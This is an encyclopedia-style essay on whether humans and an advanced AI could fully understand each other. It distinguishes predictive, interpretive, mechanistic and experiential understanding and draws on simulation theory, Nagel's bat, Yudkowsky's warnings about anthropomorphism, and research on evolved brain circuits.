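# Can Humans and an Advanced AI Fully Understand Each Other?

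## Four kinds of understanding and the argument from evolved cognition

The question of whether humans and an advanced artificial intelligence could fully understand each other extends the problem of other minds, an old topic in the philosophy of mind, to machines. People would have to understand the internal cognition of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the AGI would have to understand people, whose thinking depends on evolved reflexes, drives and neural circuits that nobody can yet model in full. If understanding a person requires a model of these mechanisms, no AI understands people yet. And if people understand others by drawing on the same mechanisms in themselves, they may be unable to understand a mind without them.

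AGI here means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, regardless of how it works internally. Published definitions differ in detail. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for them with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because they use humans as the standard for generality.

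People disagree about whether such a system already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Hassabis still puts AGI two to three years off. These definitions concern only what a system can do, which matters more here than the date. Two systems could both qualify while working quite differently inside, and neither would have to work as a human brain does.

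### How large models come to be

Engineers train today's large models rather than writing them line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. In pre-training, developers show the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong.

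A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training lowers the average penalty over a vast body of text.

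In post-training, the next stage, developers train the network further on chosen examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, and, in mathematics and programming, reward answers that a checker can confirm. Reasoning models also learn to write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a finished model.

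No one specifies at any stage what the network should represent or what steps it should take to reach an answer. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. He says that when one of them summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another. Anthropic and other companies have worked on the problem since then but have not solved it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every frontier laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing.

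This ignorance is unusual because a network is software, so its owners can read every weight and repeat every computation. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a living brain. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the mathematics specifies the system completely, so the limits on prediction come mainly from how hard the system is to understand.

### What an observer can know

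When a man burns himself on a pan, pulls his hand away, swears, and says "I'm fine", understanding him can mean several things.

*Predictive understanding* is being able to say what a mind will do. As the man's hand moved towards the pan, an observer with this understanding could have predicted that he would pull back, curse and wave away help. The observer could now predict that he will run the cold tap and go on cooking. These predictions might be based only on a record of how a thousand other cooks behaved.

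*Interpretive understanding* is being able to say what a mind believes, wants and means, so that its behavior makes sense. An observer who understands the man in this way knows that he thought the pan was cool, that he has guests waiting, and that "I'm fine" is a request to drop the subject, even though he is hurt. This kind of understanding applies less well to his snatching his hand away. He did not decide to do it, so he had no reason for it, and an observer who thinks he made a quick calculation about tissue damage has misread him.

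*Mechanistic understanding* is being able to say which internal processes produce a mind's behavior. A textbook can explain much of the snatch: nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat, a signal reaches the spinal cord, and the cord sends a command to the arm muscles without first involving the brain. But nobody can fully trace the processes in the man's brain that turned pain, embarrassment and a knowledge of English into the words "I'm fine".

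*Experiential understanding* is knowing what it is like to be that mind, if it is like anything. This observer knows how a burn feels, including how it keeps hurting after the hand has left the metal. A person born unable to feel pain could predict, interpret and explain everything the man does and still not know how the burn feels.

Experiential understanding requires only knowing what a burn of that kind is like. If it required having the man's own pain, it would be impossible for a trivial reason. Anita Avramides, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, recalls A. J. Ayer's point that if I come to have your experience through telepathy, it is then mine and not yours.

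People's ordinary understanding of one another mixes these kinds. They often interpret each other well, predict each other roughly, and assume that a burn feels much the same to others as it does to them. They know almost nothing about mechanism, and people managed without that knowledge for thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons. They also don't expect complete understanding. Alec Hyslop, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, remarks that we do not suppose we know others' inner lives in detail always, or even mostly. Besides knowing what someone feels, people want to know why he feels it and what it means to him. Avramides credits the philosopher Dan Zahavi with separating out that question, which falls under interpretive understanding.

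Whether a machine can understand anything at all is a separate dispute. Nguyen sorts the positions by what they take understanding to be: competent behaviour, the right organisation of internal states, or a connection between those states and the world through perception and action. Someone who requires the connection to the world may deny that a computer understands the man even if it predicts his every word. Using the four kinds above, that person can accept that the computer has predictive understanding and dispute the other three, which is more useful than arguing over the word "understanding" alone.

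### "Mutual" and "full"

Mutual understanding exists when each side understands the other and each can tell that the other understands it. Suppose one of the guests correctly sees that the man's hand hurts, that he is embarrassed, and that he wants the fuss to stop. He correctly sees that she is kind, easily worried and liable to go looking for bandages. So far as this goes, each understands the other. But he does not know that she doesn't believe his "I'm fine", so he hides the hand for the rest of the evening, and she, unsure whether he would welcome help, pretends not to notice. If she passes him some ice without a word and he takes it with a nod, each can now tell that the other understands, although neither has learned much about the other's character.

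The same could happen with an AI. A system might predict its user almost perfectly, and engineers might trace its every computation, without either side being able to tell what the other had understood. The section on mutual understanding covers the problem of common knowledge, which is how many layers of "she knows that he knows" the second condition requires.

Full understanding means all four kinds together, for every part of the mind that affects its behavior. No two humans meet this standard. A couple married for forty years may finish each other's sentences without knowing which neural processes produce them. They probably don't fully understand each other's experiences either. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) use the biological term *Umwelt* for the world as a given organism experiences it, and hold that every individual's is unique.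 They write that most people have the empathy and imagination to at least approximate another human's experiences. Full understanding would require more than an approximation. The man in the kitchen does not fully understand even himself, since he could not say what happened in his brain to produce "I'm fine".

So a proof that humans and an AGI cannot fully understand each other would not be enough to distinguish the AGI from a spouse. The proof would also have to show which kinds of understanding are missing, and whether they are missing for a reason that does not apply between people.

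### The argument

The argument from evolved cognition is meant to supply such a reason. The version below is a reconstruction and does not use any one philosopher's wording. An *evolved mechanism* is a reflex, drive, emotion or neural circuit that humans evolved through natural selection and that general reasoning alone would not produce.

1. Human thought, feeling and speech depend on evolved mechanisms.
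2. Fully understanding a mind requires a model of the mechanisms it depends on.
3. Nobody can yet build that model for humans.

*So no AI can yet fully understand a human.*

4. Humans understand other minds chiefly by using their own as the model.
5. That model fails for a mind without the same mechanisms.

*So humans cannot understand an AGI in their usual way.*

Premise 1 is clearly true of the snatched hand, but much less clearly true of the remark that followed. Dietrich and colleagues cite work by the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and others holding that nobody can understand human intelligence apart from human senses, movement and surroundings. They add that most researchers since the 1990s have accepted motivation as an integral part of intelligence. This supports some dependence but doesn't settle how far it extends to, say, a proof in algebra or the meaning of the word "fine". The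 section "Reflexes, drives and neural circuits, and how far they can be modelled" tests the premise for behaviour and feeling, and "Bodily experience and the meaning of human words" tests it for language.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because full understanding includes mechanistic understanding. People can still disagree about how detailed the model must be. It might have to represent individual neurons, or rules as coarse as "pain makes people short-tempered" might be enough. People can also disagree about whether anything less than full understanding requires such a model. If an AI can predict and interpret people well without one, the first conclusion still holds but matters much less. The section "Predicting people without simulating their brains" covers this possibility.

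In support of premise 3, Dietrich and colleagues write that we do not know how human intelligence works, either as a set of algorithms or as activity in neurons and bodies. They add that we still do not know what concepts are or what categorisation is. But "nobody" in the premise has to cover machines as well as people, and human ignorance does not show that an AGI would be equally ignorant. A system that outdid human neuroscientists might supply the missing model itself, which is why the conclusion includes the word "yet". The section on reflexes, drives and circuits describes how far the modelling has got.

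The second half of the argument starts from the most familiar account of how anyone knows about other minds. Hyslop illustrates it with a burn. When I burn myself, it hurts, and I cry out and wince. Other people do the same when they touch something hot, so I infer that they are in pain too. Hyslop thinks ordinary people are most likely to explain their certainty about other minds this way, though many philosophers now prefer a different justification. Philosophers are debating what *entitles* us to believe in other minds, whereas premise 4 is a claim about what people actually do, so it needs evidence from psychology. "Understanding another mind by imagining oneself in its place" examines that evidence and premise 5.

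Hyslop's own defence of the inference shows why premise 5 has some force. He thinks it is safer to reason from like causes to like effects. For example, your nervous system resembles mine, so it probably produces similar states. He warns against reasoning from like effects to like causes, since another body might wince for purely physical reasons, without pain. When a language model prints "ouch", the effect is like ours but the cause is different. Dietrich and colleagues say that artificial neural networks bear only the most abstract resemblance to systems that aim to replicate real neurons, and that there is no convincing evidence that brains learn by the error-correction method widely used in deep learning. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports another difference. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play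 chess, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sees no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities in language models.

However, these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and could have picked up patterns of human thought from it without having the mechanisms that first produced those patterns. We therefore have to find out case by case how badly the human model fails.

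The second conclusion also falls short of the claim that people tend to hear in it, that humans cannot understand an AGI. The premises rule out one route to understanding, but others may exist. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we believe in other people's minds, as physicists believe in electrons, because they best explain what we observe. Avramides notes that supporters of this approach see an advantage in its not starting from the observer's own case, since it can then apply to creatures who think and feel in ways unlike ours. Critics, including Andrew Melnyk, reply that it cannot provide the intrinsic content of a mental state, such as the hurtfulness of pain, unless the observer already knows that content from experience. On their view, the approach might allow prediction and interpretation but not experiential understanding.

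Researchers can also study an AI in ways they can't study a human stranger. They can ask it the same question a thousand times with one word changed, and they can inspect and alter its internal states while it answers. "Interpreting an AI from what it says and does" and "Reading an AI's internal states" cover what these methods have achieved. The methods might still reach a limit if an AI uses concepts that match no human one, or if some truths about it are beyond any human mind. Separate sections discuss these two possibilities.

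## Understanding another mind by imagining oneself in its place

The guest who passed the man some ice had worked out that his hand hurt and that he wanted no fuss. She may have done so by imagining herself at the stove with a burned hand and a room full of visitors. According to premise 4, people understand other minds mainly in this way, and according to premise 5, the method fails for a mind without the same evolved mechanisms. Both premises are partly right, but premise 4 overstates how much people rely on imagination, and premise 5 lumps together several kinds of knowledge that require different amounts of similarity between minds.

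### Simulation and theory

Philosophers call the first account of mind-reading "simulation theory". Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed its modern form in separate articles in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later developed it as a theory that experiments could test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), whose current version Gordon co-wrote, illustrates it with a game of chess. To work out my opponent's next move, I imagine having her position and her goals. I feed these pretend beliefs and desires into the process I use to choose my own moves, and I attribute the resulting decision to her. The process runs "off-line", so the decision doesn't make me reach for a piece. I don't need to know anything about how people make decisions, because I use my own ability to make them.

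Goldman divides the process into three stages. The guest first simulates the man's situation and comes to feel faintly embarrassed herself. She then looks inward and recognises the state as embarrassment. Finally, she judges that the man is embarrassed. Gordon thinks the middle stage is unnecessary. He borrows Gareth Evans's observation that people usually find out what they believe by looking at the world. If someone asks whether I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, I think about the two cities rather than inspect my mind. Gordon says we do the same for others once we have imagined ourselves in their position. To find out what the man believed about the pan, the guest considers how it would have looked from where he stood.

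The rival account, called theory-theory, holds that people apply a body of general knowledge about minds, most of which they could not state. One of its laws might be that if someone wants a thing and believes a certain action will get it, she will decide to do it, other things being equal. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argue that children build this theory much as scientists do, by collecting evidence and revising their hypotheses. Others think its core is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model and test it. Simulation theorists say we don't have to build a model to predict other people, because we can use our own minds as the model.

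People's mistakes give some support to simulation theory. We tend to assume that others know what we know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Simulation theory predicts this, because simulating someone who lacks our knowledge requires holding that knowledge back, which is hard. Other cases favour theory. Heal, although a simulationist, points out that if you have taken a drug, I can't work out what it will do to your mind by imagining that I have taken it. I need to know what the drug does. She concludes that simulation works for thinking in which one thought gives a reason for the next, and that we need a theory for states that merely cause one another.

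Most researchers now accept some mixture of the two, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence does not establish how much each contributes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* reports that since the early 2000s a number of philosophers and cognitive scientists have denied that mind-reading of either kind plays the primary role in social understanding. For example, a diner who asks for the bill expects the waiter to bring it because that is what waiters do, and she need not think about his beliefs. So "chiefly" in premise 4 is stronger than the evidence supports. It would be safer to say that people often use their own minds as a model, particularly when they have no rule to go by.

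### What mirror neurons were supposed to prove

For a while, neuroscientists seemed to have found simulation in the brain. Around 1990, Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma was recording from single neurons in a part of the macaque brain that controls actions such as grasping. Some of the neurons that fired when a monkey grasped an object also fired when it sat still and watched an experimenter grasp one while setting up the next trial. The group named them mirror neurons. Later studies suggested that humans have similar mechanisms for actions, disgust, pain and touch. In 2003, for example, Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded to both.

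Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman connected mirror neurons with simulation theory in 1998. In the strongest version of this idea, an observer understands someone's action because her own brain reproduces the intention behind it.

Gregory Hickok objected in 2009 that the recordings showed only a correlation. If mirror neurons produce the understanding of actions, damage to them should impair it. Nobody had tested this in monkeys, and the evidence from people with brain damage was inconclusive at best. Pierre Jacob suggested that the causation might run the other way. Perhaps the observer works out the intention by some other means, then uses mirror neurons to predict the next movement.

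The evidence for simulation theory is better for emotions. Huntington's disease damages the mechanism for disgust, among other things. People with the disease have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, even though they can see the faces well enough and still know what disgust is. Simulation theory predicts this. But they can still recognise disgust from visual cues other than the face. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concluded in 2013 that people must read disgust in two ways, through simulation and through knowledge. These patients have lost much of their ability to simulate disgust but can still use what they know about it.

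### How different is too different?

In 1987 Daniel Dennett argued that simulating another mind is really just applying a theory of it. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know about physics. He asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman agreed with him about the bridge, but replied that another person is similar enough to me that I can run the process myself and observe the result. So the leading simulation theorists accept something close to premise 5, that simulating a radically different system requires a theory of it.

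Frank Jackson then objected that a simulator must at least have the theory that other people resemble her. The usual answer is that she doesn't need this theory. Simulation works because people are in fact alike, whether or not she knows it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows chemistry. This seems right, but if people can simulate another mind without first checking that it is similar to theirs, they can also simulate one that isn't, and they may get no warning that the answer is worthless.

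Studying people whose minds differ from one another can help show how different two minds can be before simulation fails. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, introduced the phrase "double empathy problem" in 2012. Psychologists had usually attributed failures of understanding between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. Milton argued that non-autistic people are also bad at understanding autistic people. If he is right, two autistic people should understand each other better than a mixed pair does.

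Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a version of this prediction in 2020. A researcher told a story to one participant, who retold it to a second, and so on down a chain. Some chains contained only autistic people, some only non-autistic people, and some alternated between the two. The story lost detail faster in the mixed chains, while the all-autistic chains did about as well as the all-non-autistic ones. Participants in the mixed chains also reported less rapport. But in a larger study published in 2025, Crompton and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much of the story the three kinds of chain passed on.

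The larger study should count for more, so the claim that information gets lost between autistic and non-autistic people now looks doubtful. Both experiments support the claim that autistic people communicate well with each other. It's less clear what we can learn about simulation from either one. Retelling a story mostly requires listening, remembering and speaking clearly, and a person could do all of this while badly misjudging how the listener feels. Autistic and non-autistic people also share nearly all their evolved mechanisms, so even a large effect would have been weak evidence about a mind that has none of them.

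### Projecting human thinking onto evolution and machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks this method fails badly for minds that work differently from ours. He argues in *Humans in Funny Suits* that our ancestors never had to model such minds in detail. A brain is so complicated that he thinks learning to predict one from scratch would take lifetimes of scientific work. We can predict other people only because we can make our own brains imitate theirs, using machinery we don't understand. He calls this "empathic inference". It gives us no way to grasp an emotion we have never felt, or the absence of one we can't help feeling. An alien without a sense of humour might have no idea why anyone would want to watch a Marx Brothers film, even if it were told better jokes.

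In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), Yudkowsky gives an example from the history of biology. Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators would evolve to restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, as a human tribe facing a shortage might well agree to do. Michael Wade later created in the laboratory the extreme conditions under which selection between groups could outweigh selection between individuals. By Yudkowsky's account, Wade repeatedly selected populations of flour beetles that had few adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to breed less.

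Yudkowsky explains that a human planner searches for solutions that humans would like, and is so good at it that eating the neighbours' daughters never comes to mind. Natural selection has no such filter. He adds that hardly anyone makes this mistake openly, by saying "I would do it this way, so evolution will too". Instead, people reach the conclusion first and then find a reason why evolution would have to produce the same result. He says they do the same with AI when they explain why any intelligent machine must reason as they do. One reader objected that human groups short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours, a possibility that Yudkowsky had apparently missed too. Yudkowsky replied that people usually project their own kind of society.

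Projecting human thinking onto natural selection is a good example of the error, but an extreme one, because natural selection has no mind at all. The example also dates from 2008, before anyone had trained a large language model. The opposing view is that a system trained on human culture is the one machine that the human analogy suits. What people write depends on their beliefs, moods and motives, so a network that represents these in some form will predict the text better. Supporters also argue that it would be strange to ignore humans when they are the only other example we have of general intelligence. They think the success of neural networks lends the comparison some support, since these networks were loosely inspired by brains and turned out to need a long period of learning.

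However, a barely visible change to a picture can make an image classifier go from a correct answer to an absurd one. The gap between human and machine perception may still be smaller than this suggests, because people shown such images can guess the machine's wrong answers better than chance.

Hyslop's warning against inferring similar causes from similar effects is a more serious objection. A language model can write a convincing letter from an exhausted person without needing sleep itself. Someone who uses her own mind as a guide to the system may predict the letter and still be wrong about the system that wrote it.

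Heal's distinction between reasons and mere causes helps show where the human model should hold. If someone asks an AGI to multiply 17 by 24, I can predict its answer by working out that the product is 408. Gordon's method works here too, since a well-informed system will say that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield for the same reason that I do. I don't need to share the system's reflexes or drives, because each question has a right answer that we are both likely to find. When the system gets something wrong, though, the error may come from its training or architecture rather than from reasons I could follow, like the effects of an unfamiliar drug. The human model is therefore less reliable for predicting when the AI will be wrong, which is what users most need to predict.

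Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied predictions of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants saw whether a respondent, either a person or a language model, had answered one question correctly, and predicted whether the same respondent would get another right. They predicted fairly well for people and much worse for language models. A person who can do calculus can nearly always do long division, but a language model may have a harder skill without the easier one. The study also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because its good answers lead them to trust it on too many other questions.

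Those models are now old, and the mismatch may have grown or shrunk since. The study also does not show that the participants were simulating anything. They may have been applying a theory about which human abilities go together. If so, they could learn a better theory with practice, but an error that came from the way their own minds work would be much harder to correct.

### The bat

The best-known argument about experiential understanding is Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel says that a creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. He assumes that bats have such experience. Many bats find their way by echolocation, which does not work like any human sense. A person trying to imagine being a bat can draw only on human experience. He can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in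 his mouth and hanging upside down all day, but he would learn only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

Nagel also argues that learning more physiology would not be enough to understand what it is like to be a bat, because creatures with very different senses could all understand physical facts, whereas the facts about how echolocation feels are tied to a bat's point of view.

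Nagel denies that we can have experiential understanding of a mind sufficiently unlike ours. He thinks the bat's experience has a definite character, and he warns against concluding that it has none just because we can't conceive of it. He allows that we can know some general things about it, such as that bats feel pain, fear and hunger, and that their sonar gives them a kind of three-dimensional perception of what lies ahead. He says we do not yet understand how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. He ends by proposing what he calls an objective phenomenology, which would describe experiences, at least in part, to creatures that cannot have them. He thinks the structure of perception might suit this kind of description, though the description would leave something out.

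In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell tries to describe some of that structure. She grants that we can't know how an alien's or an AI's experiences feel, but she thinks we can work out what they might leave unspecified. Her first example comes from human vision. When she looks straight ahead, a lavender water bottle at the edge of her view seems coloured, but not any particular colour. The eye has far fewer colour-sensitive cells away from the centre of the retina, and the brain averages their signals. Since the physiology matches what she notices in her own experience, she concludes that the experience really lacks a precise hue.

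In another example, a person hears a baby crying somewhere to the right, but the sound doesn't seem to come from an exact spot. A barn owl can locate a sound to within two or three degrees, and an owl that could reflect on this might find it inconceivable to hear a cry without hearing exactly where it was. Yetter-Chappell thinks we make the owl's mistake when we assume that every visual experience must put objects in exact places. If an experience can leave out a little detail, she argues, any limit on how much it could leave out would be arbitrary. Some possible mind might then see a tree as somewhere in space but not in any particular place. An AI's internal code for an object could easily record that it is red and round but omit its texture, or place it only in the right half of the scene.

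She notes that a representation can easily leave out details, and that the surprising claim is about experience. Her argument shows at most that such experiences are possible, not whether any AI has them. Her method would also be harder to use on a language model. With the water bottle, she had both the physiology and a report she could trust. A language model learned to talk about experience from human writing, so it might describe a sharp or blurry visual field without having either. Still, her reply shows that Nagel's argument leaves open the possibility that people could learn how an AI's experience is organised, if it has any, without ever knowing how it feels.

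### Mind-reading without simulation

If people could not simulate an AGI, they could still use theory, the other half of the hybrid account. Yudkowsky's own example shows that this can work. Biologists eventually stopped expecting evolution to behave like a considerate planner, and he credits decisive experiments and clear mathematics with changing their minds. They now predict natural selection well without imagining themselves in its place. In *Sympathetic Minds*, he describes empathy as a human way of predicting other minds, but not the only possible way. There he has in mind an AI that models people directly, but people can also write down a theory of an AI and test it.

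Evolution follows fairly simple rules, but a large neural network may be as hard to understand as the brains that Yudkowsky thought would take lifetimes to figure out. Researchers can look inside the network, but an ordinary user must rely on rules of thumb.

Rules of thumb work better among people than they would with an AGI, because simulating another person helps us see when a rule doesn't apply. If I know that little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and he has just found one, I can infer that he is happy without imagining anything. But if he finds the dollar next to his own wallet, which someone has emptied, I know at once that the rule fails, probably because I put myself in his place. A user may notice that a model always backs down when she corrects it, but she has no comparable sense of when it won't, and may have to find out by trying.

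She would also lose the ability to read feelings quickly from a face or voice, as people with Huntington's disease partly do with disgust. This may matter little with an AI, since a synthetic voice can sound worried whatever is going on inside the system. She could still draw conclusions about the AI from the problem it faces or from its record.

Gordon thinks she would lose something more basic. On his view, regarding a thing as having a mind means regarding it as another "I", someone whose place one might imagine taking. A person who could not regard the AGI this way would not think of it as having a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this would make her worse at mind-reading in practice, since she might still predict and explain the system's behaviour, and coordinate with it, by using a theory of its internal states. She would then have much of what people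 ordinarily want from understanding each other, even if she could not think of the AGI as having a mind.

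## Reflexes, drives and neural circuits, and how far they can be modelled

An AGI that never felt hunger or pain could not put itself in a person's place either, and would need a theory of whatever it lacked. The size of that theory depends on premise 1, that human thought, feeling and speech depend on evolved mechanisms. Premise 3, that nobody can yet model those mechanisms, is true, and nobody is close to doing so. Premise 1 is also true, but researchers disagree about how much of a person's thinking comes from inborn mechanisms.

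### From the spinal cord to social life

The reflex that pulled the man's hand off the pan is about as simple as evolved mechanisms get, since a chain of a few neurons can carry it out. But it doesn't work in isolation. If he had been carrying his guests' dinner in a hot dish, signals from his brain might have held the reflex back until he reached the table. Someone who modelled only his spinal cord would miss this and predict that he would drop the dish.

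The brainstem, which joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain, contains more elaborate circuits. One circuit in mice detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and makes the animal run. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives this example in *Two Subsystems* (2026), part of his series on how an AGI might resemble a brain. The brainstem also contains maps that help turn a person's eyes towards a sudden flash or noise.

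Drives such as hunger and thirst work more slowly than reflexes, and the animal has to find its own way to satisfy them. They depend heavily on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Pain is partly a drive too. After the reflex, the burn still hurts, and the man wants the pain to stop.

Fear shows that everyday names for emotions are a poor guide to the mechanisms that produce them. A woman whom researchers call SM lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. She handled snakes and walked through a haunted house without fear. But in an experiment that Justin Feinstein and colleagues published in 2013, she panicked when she inhaled air rich in carbon dioxide. So at least two mechanisms produce what English speakers call fear, and SM had lost only one of them.

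The circuits behind social drives are the hardest to identify. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues stimulated a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Byrnes thinks that human love, guilt, jealousy and sense of fairness also develop from innate circuits, though he doesn't expect each circuit to match one English word. If he is right, such a circuit underlies the man's embarrassment in front of his guests, but nobody has found it.

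### Hunger, from an empty stomach to a conversation

Researchers can trace the causes of hunger further than those of most drives. If the man has eaten nothing since breakfast, his stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin. If he keeps fasting, his fat also releases less of the hormone leptin. Both changes make the AgRP neurons in his hypothalamus more active. When experimenters switch these neurons on in a well-fed mouse, it starts eating within minutes.

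In Byrnes's sketch, the hunger circuitry produces the sensation of hunger and, at the same time, makes food more rewarding, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. In 2018, Amber Alhadeff and colleagues found that hungry mice reacted much less than usual to lasting pain from inflammation, but just as much to a brief painful stimulus. They traced the effect from the AgRP neurons to a relay for pain signals at the back of the brain.

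If people work the same way, the hungry man would pull his hand away as fast as ever, but the burn would bother him less afterwards. His "I'm fine" would be slightly closer to the truth, and he probably wouldn't know that hunger was part of the reason.

The best evidence that hunger changes what people think and talk about comes from an experiment in 1944 and 1945, in which Ancel Keys and colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave 36 volunteers about half their usual food for six months. The men became preoccupied with food and talked about it constantly, and some started collecting cookbooks.

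Byrnes points out that the innate parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus, have no direct access to learned concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce. The idea of a cookbook is also learned, so the path from a hunger signal to a remark about a recipe runs through the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and depends on what each man happened to know. Neuroscientists can follow the first part of that path cell by cell in a mouse, but they cannot follow the rest in anyone.

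This suggests a more careful version of premise 1, that evolved mechanisms influence what people care about and attend to much more than they influence what follows from what. Hunger may affect whether a woman attempts a sum, how soon she gives up and whether she makes a mistake, but it doesn't change the right answer.

### How much of the brain is innate?

Byrnes's *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (2026) puts more than 90% of the brain's volume in what he calls the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. He thinks these parts begin life producing signals no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only by learning. They start with innate learning rules and an innate large-scale layout, so they are not blank slates, but their content has to come from experience, as it does in an artificial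 network that starts with random weights.

The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds specific instructions that do not need to be learned, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. It also trains the Learning Subsystem by sending it reward signals. Byrnes uses this to explain how squirrels and people can end up so different despite having broadly similar learning machinery. To simplify, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, and a human's rewards high social status.

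The division would explain why the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the brainstem. The cortex may well learn to recognise an expanding dark shape, but which neurons represent it depends on the animal's experience, so genes cannot connect those neurons to an escape circuit in advance. Genes can make that connection only with a detector whose location is fixed before birth.

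The evidence for this picture is suggestive. The cortex has a similar structure throughout, although different areas handle sight, speech and planning, and a single learning algorithm given different inputs could produce that result. Byrnes also cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who say the cortex does not control a newborn's movements and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But he says his confidence comes mostly from years of finding that the assumption helps him explain other facts, which is hard for anyone else to check, and he isn't sure how many neuroscientists agree with him. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by a researcher with similar ideas, calls his work a remarkable synthesis.

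By contrast, evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the mind consists largely of specialised programs that evolved for particular problems, including recognising faces, finding food and choosing mates. At the other extreme, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay from the early years of deep learning, argues that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. On that view, people are born with only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits.

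The essay's best-known evidence is a 2000 study in which Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as usual. Similarly, some blind people who have learned to find their way by making clicks and listening for echoes process these sounds largely in what would normally be visual cortex. These results make it hard to believe that the visual cortex comes with a complete innate program for vision. They provide much less evidence about jealousy or disgust, for which nobody has tried a similar rerouting experiment.

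If the evolutionary psychologists are right, anyone who wants to model people has to work out a large number of special programs, each with its own history. If the brain is a universal learner, they need one learning algorithm, a short list of rewards and a great deal of information about what the person has experienced. Byrnes's view of the cortex is close to the universal-learner view. But he thinks the circuits behind human social drives could turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess", and those would have to be modelled as well.

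Even the universal learner would not be simple to model as an adult, because, like a trained language model, it would be full of learned content that nobody wrote and that could not easily be explained. The dispute is therefore mainly about what all humans share. A mechanistic understanding of a particular forty-year-old man would also require understanding what his cortex had learned over his lifetime.

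Byrnes also thinks a general intelligence probably needs innate curiosity, at least early in learning, but does not need social instincts. His evidence is that people whose social instincts differ greatly, including high-functioning sociopaths he has known, can still understand science and make elaborate plans. Personal acquaintance is weak evidence, and even sociopaths have some social drives. But if he is right, an AGI could match people at most cognitive tasks while lacking many of the drives behind human behaviour.

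### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of mouse

The most direct way to model all this would be to copy it. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computational model that aims to match a brain's biological components and its internal, causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Building one requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a way to model both. Max Schons, who led the report, told the Allen Institute in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that emulation means replicating the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour, whereas large language models, in a sense, only simulate brains.

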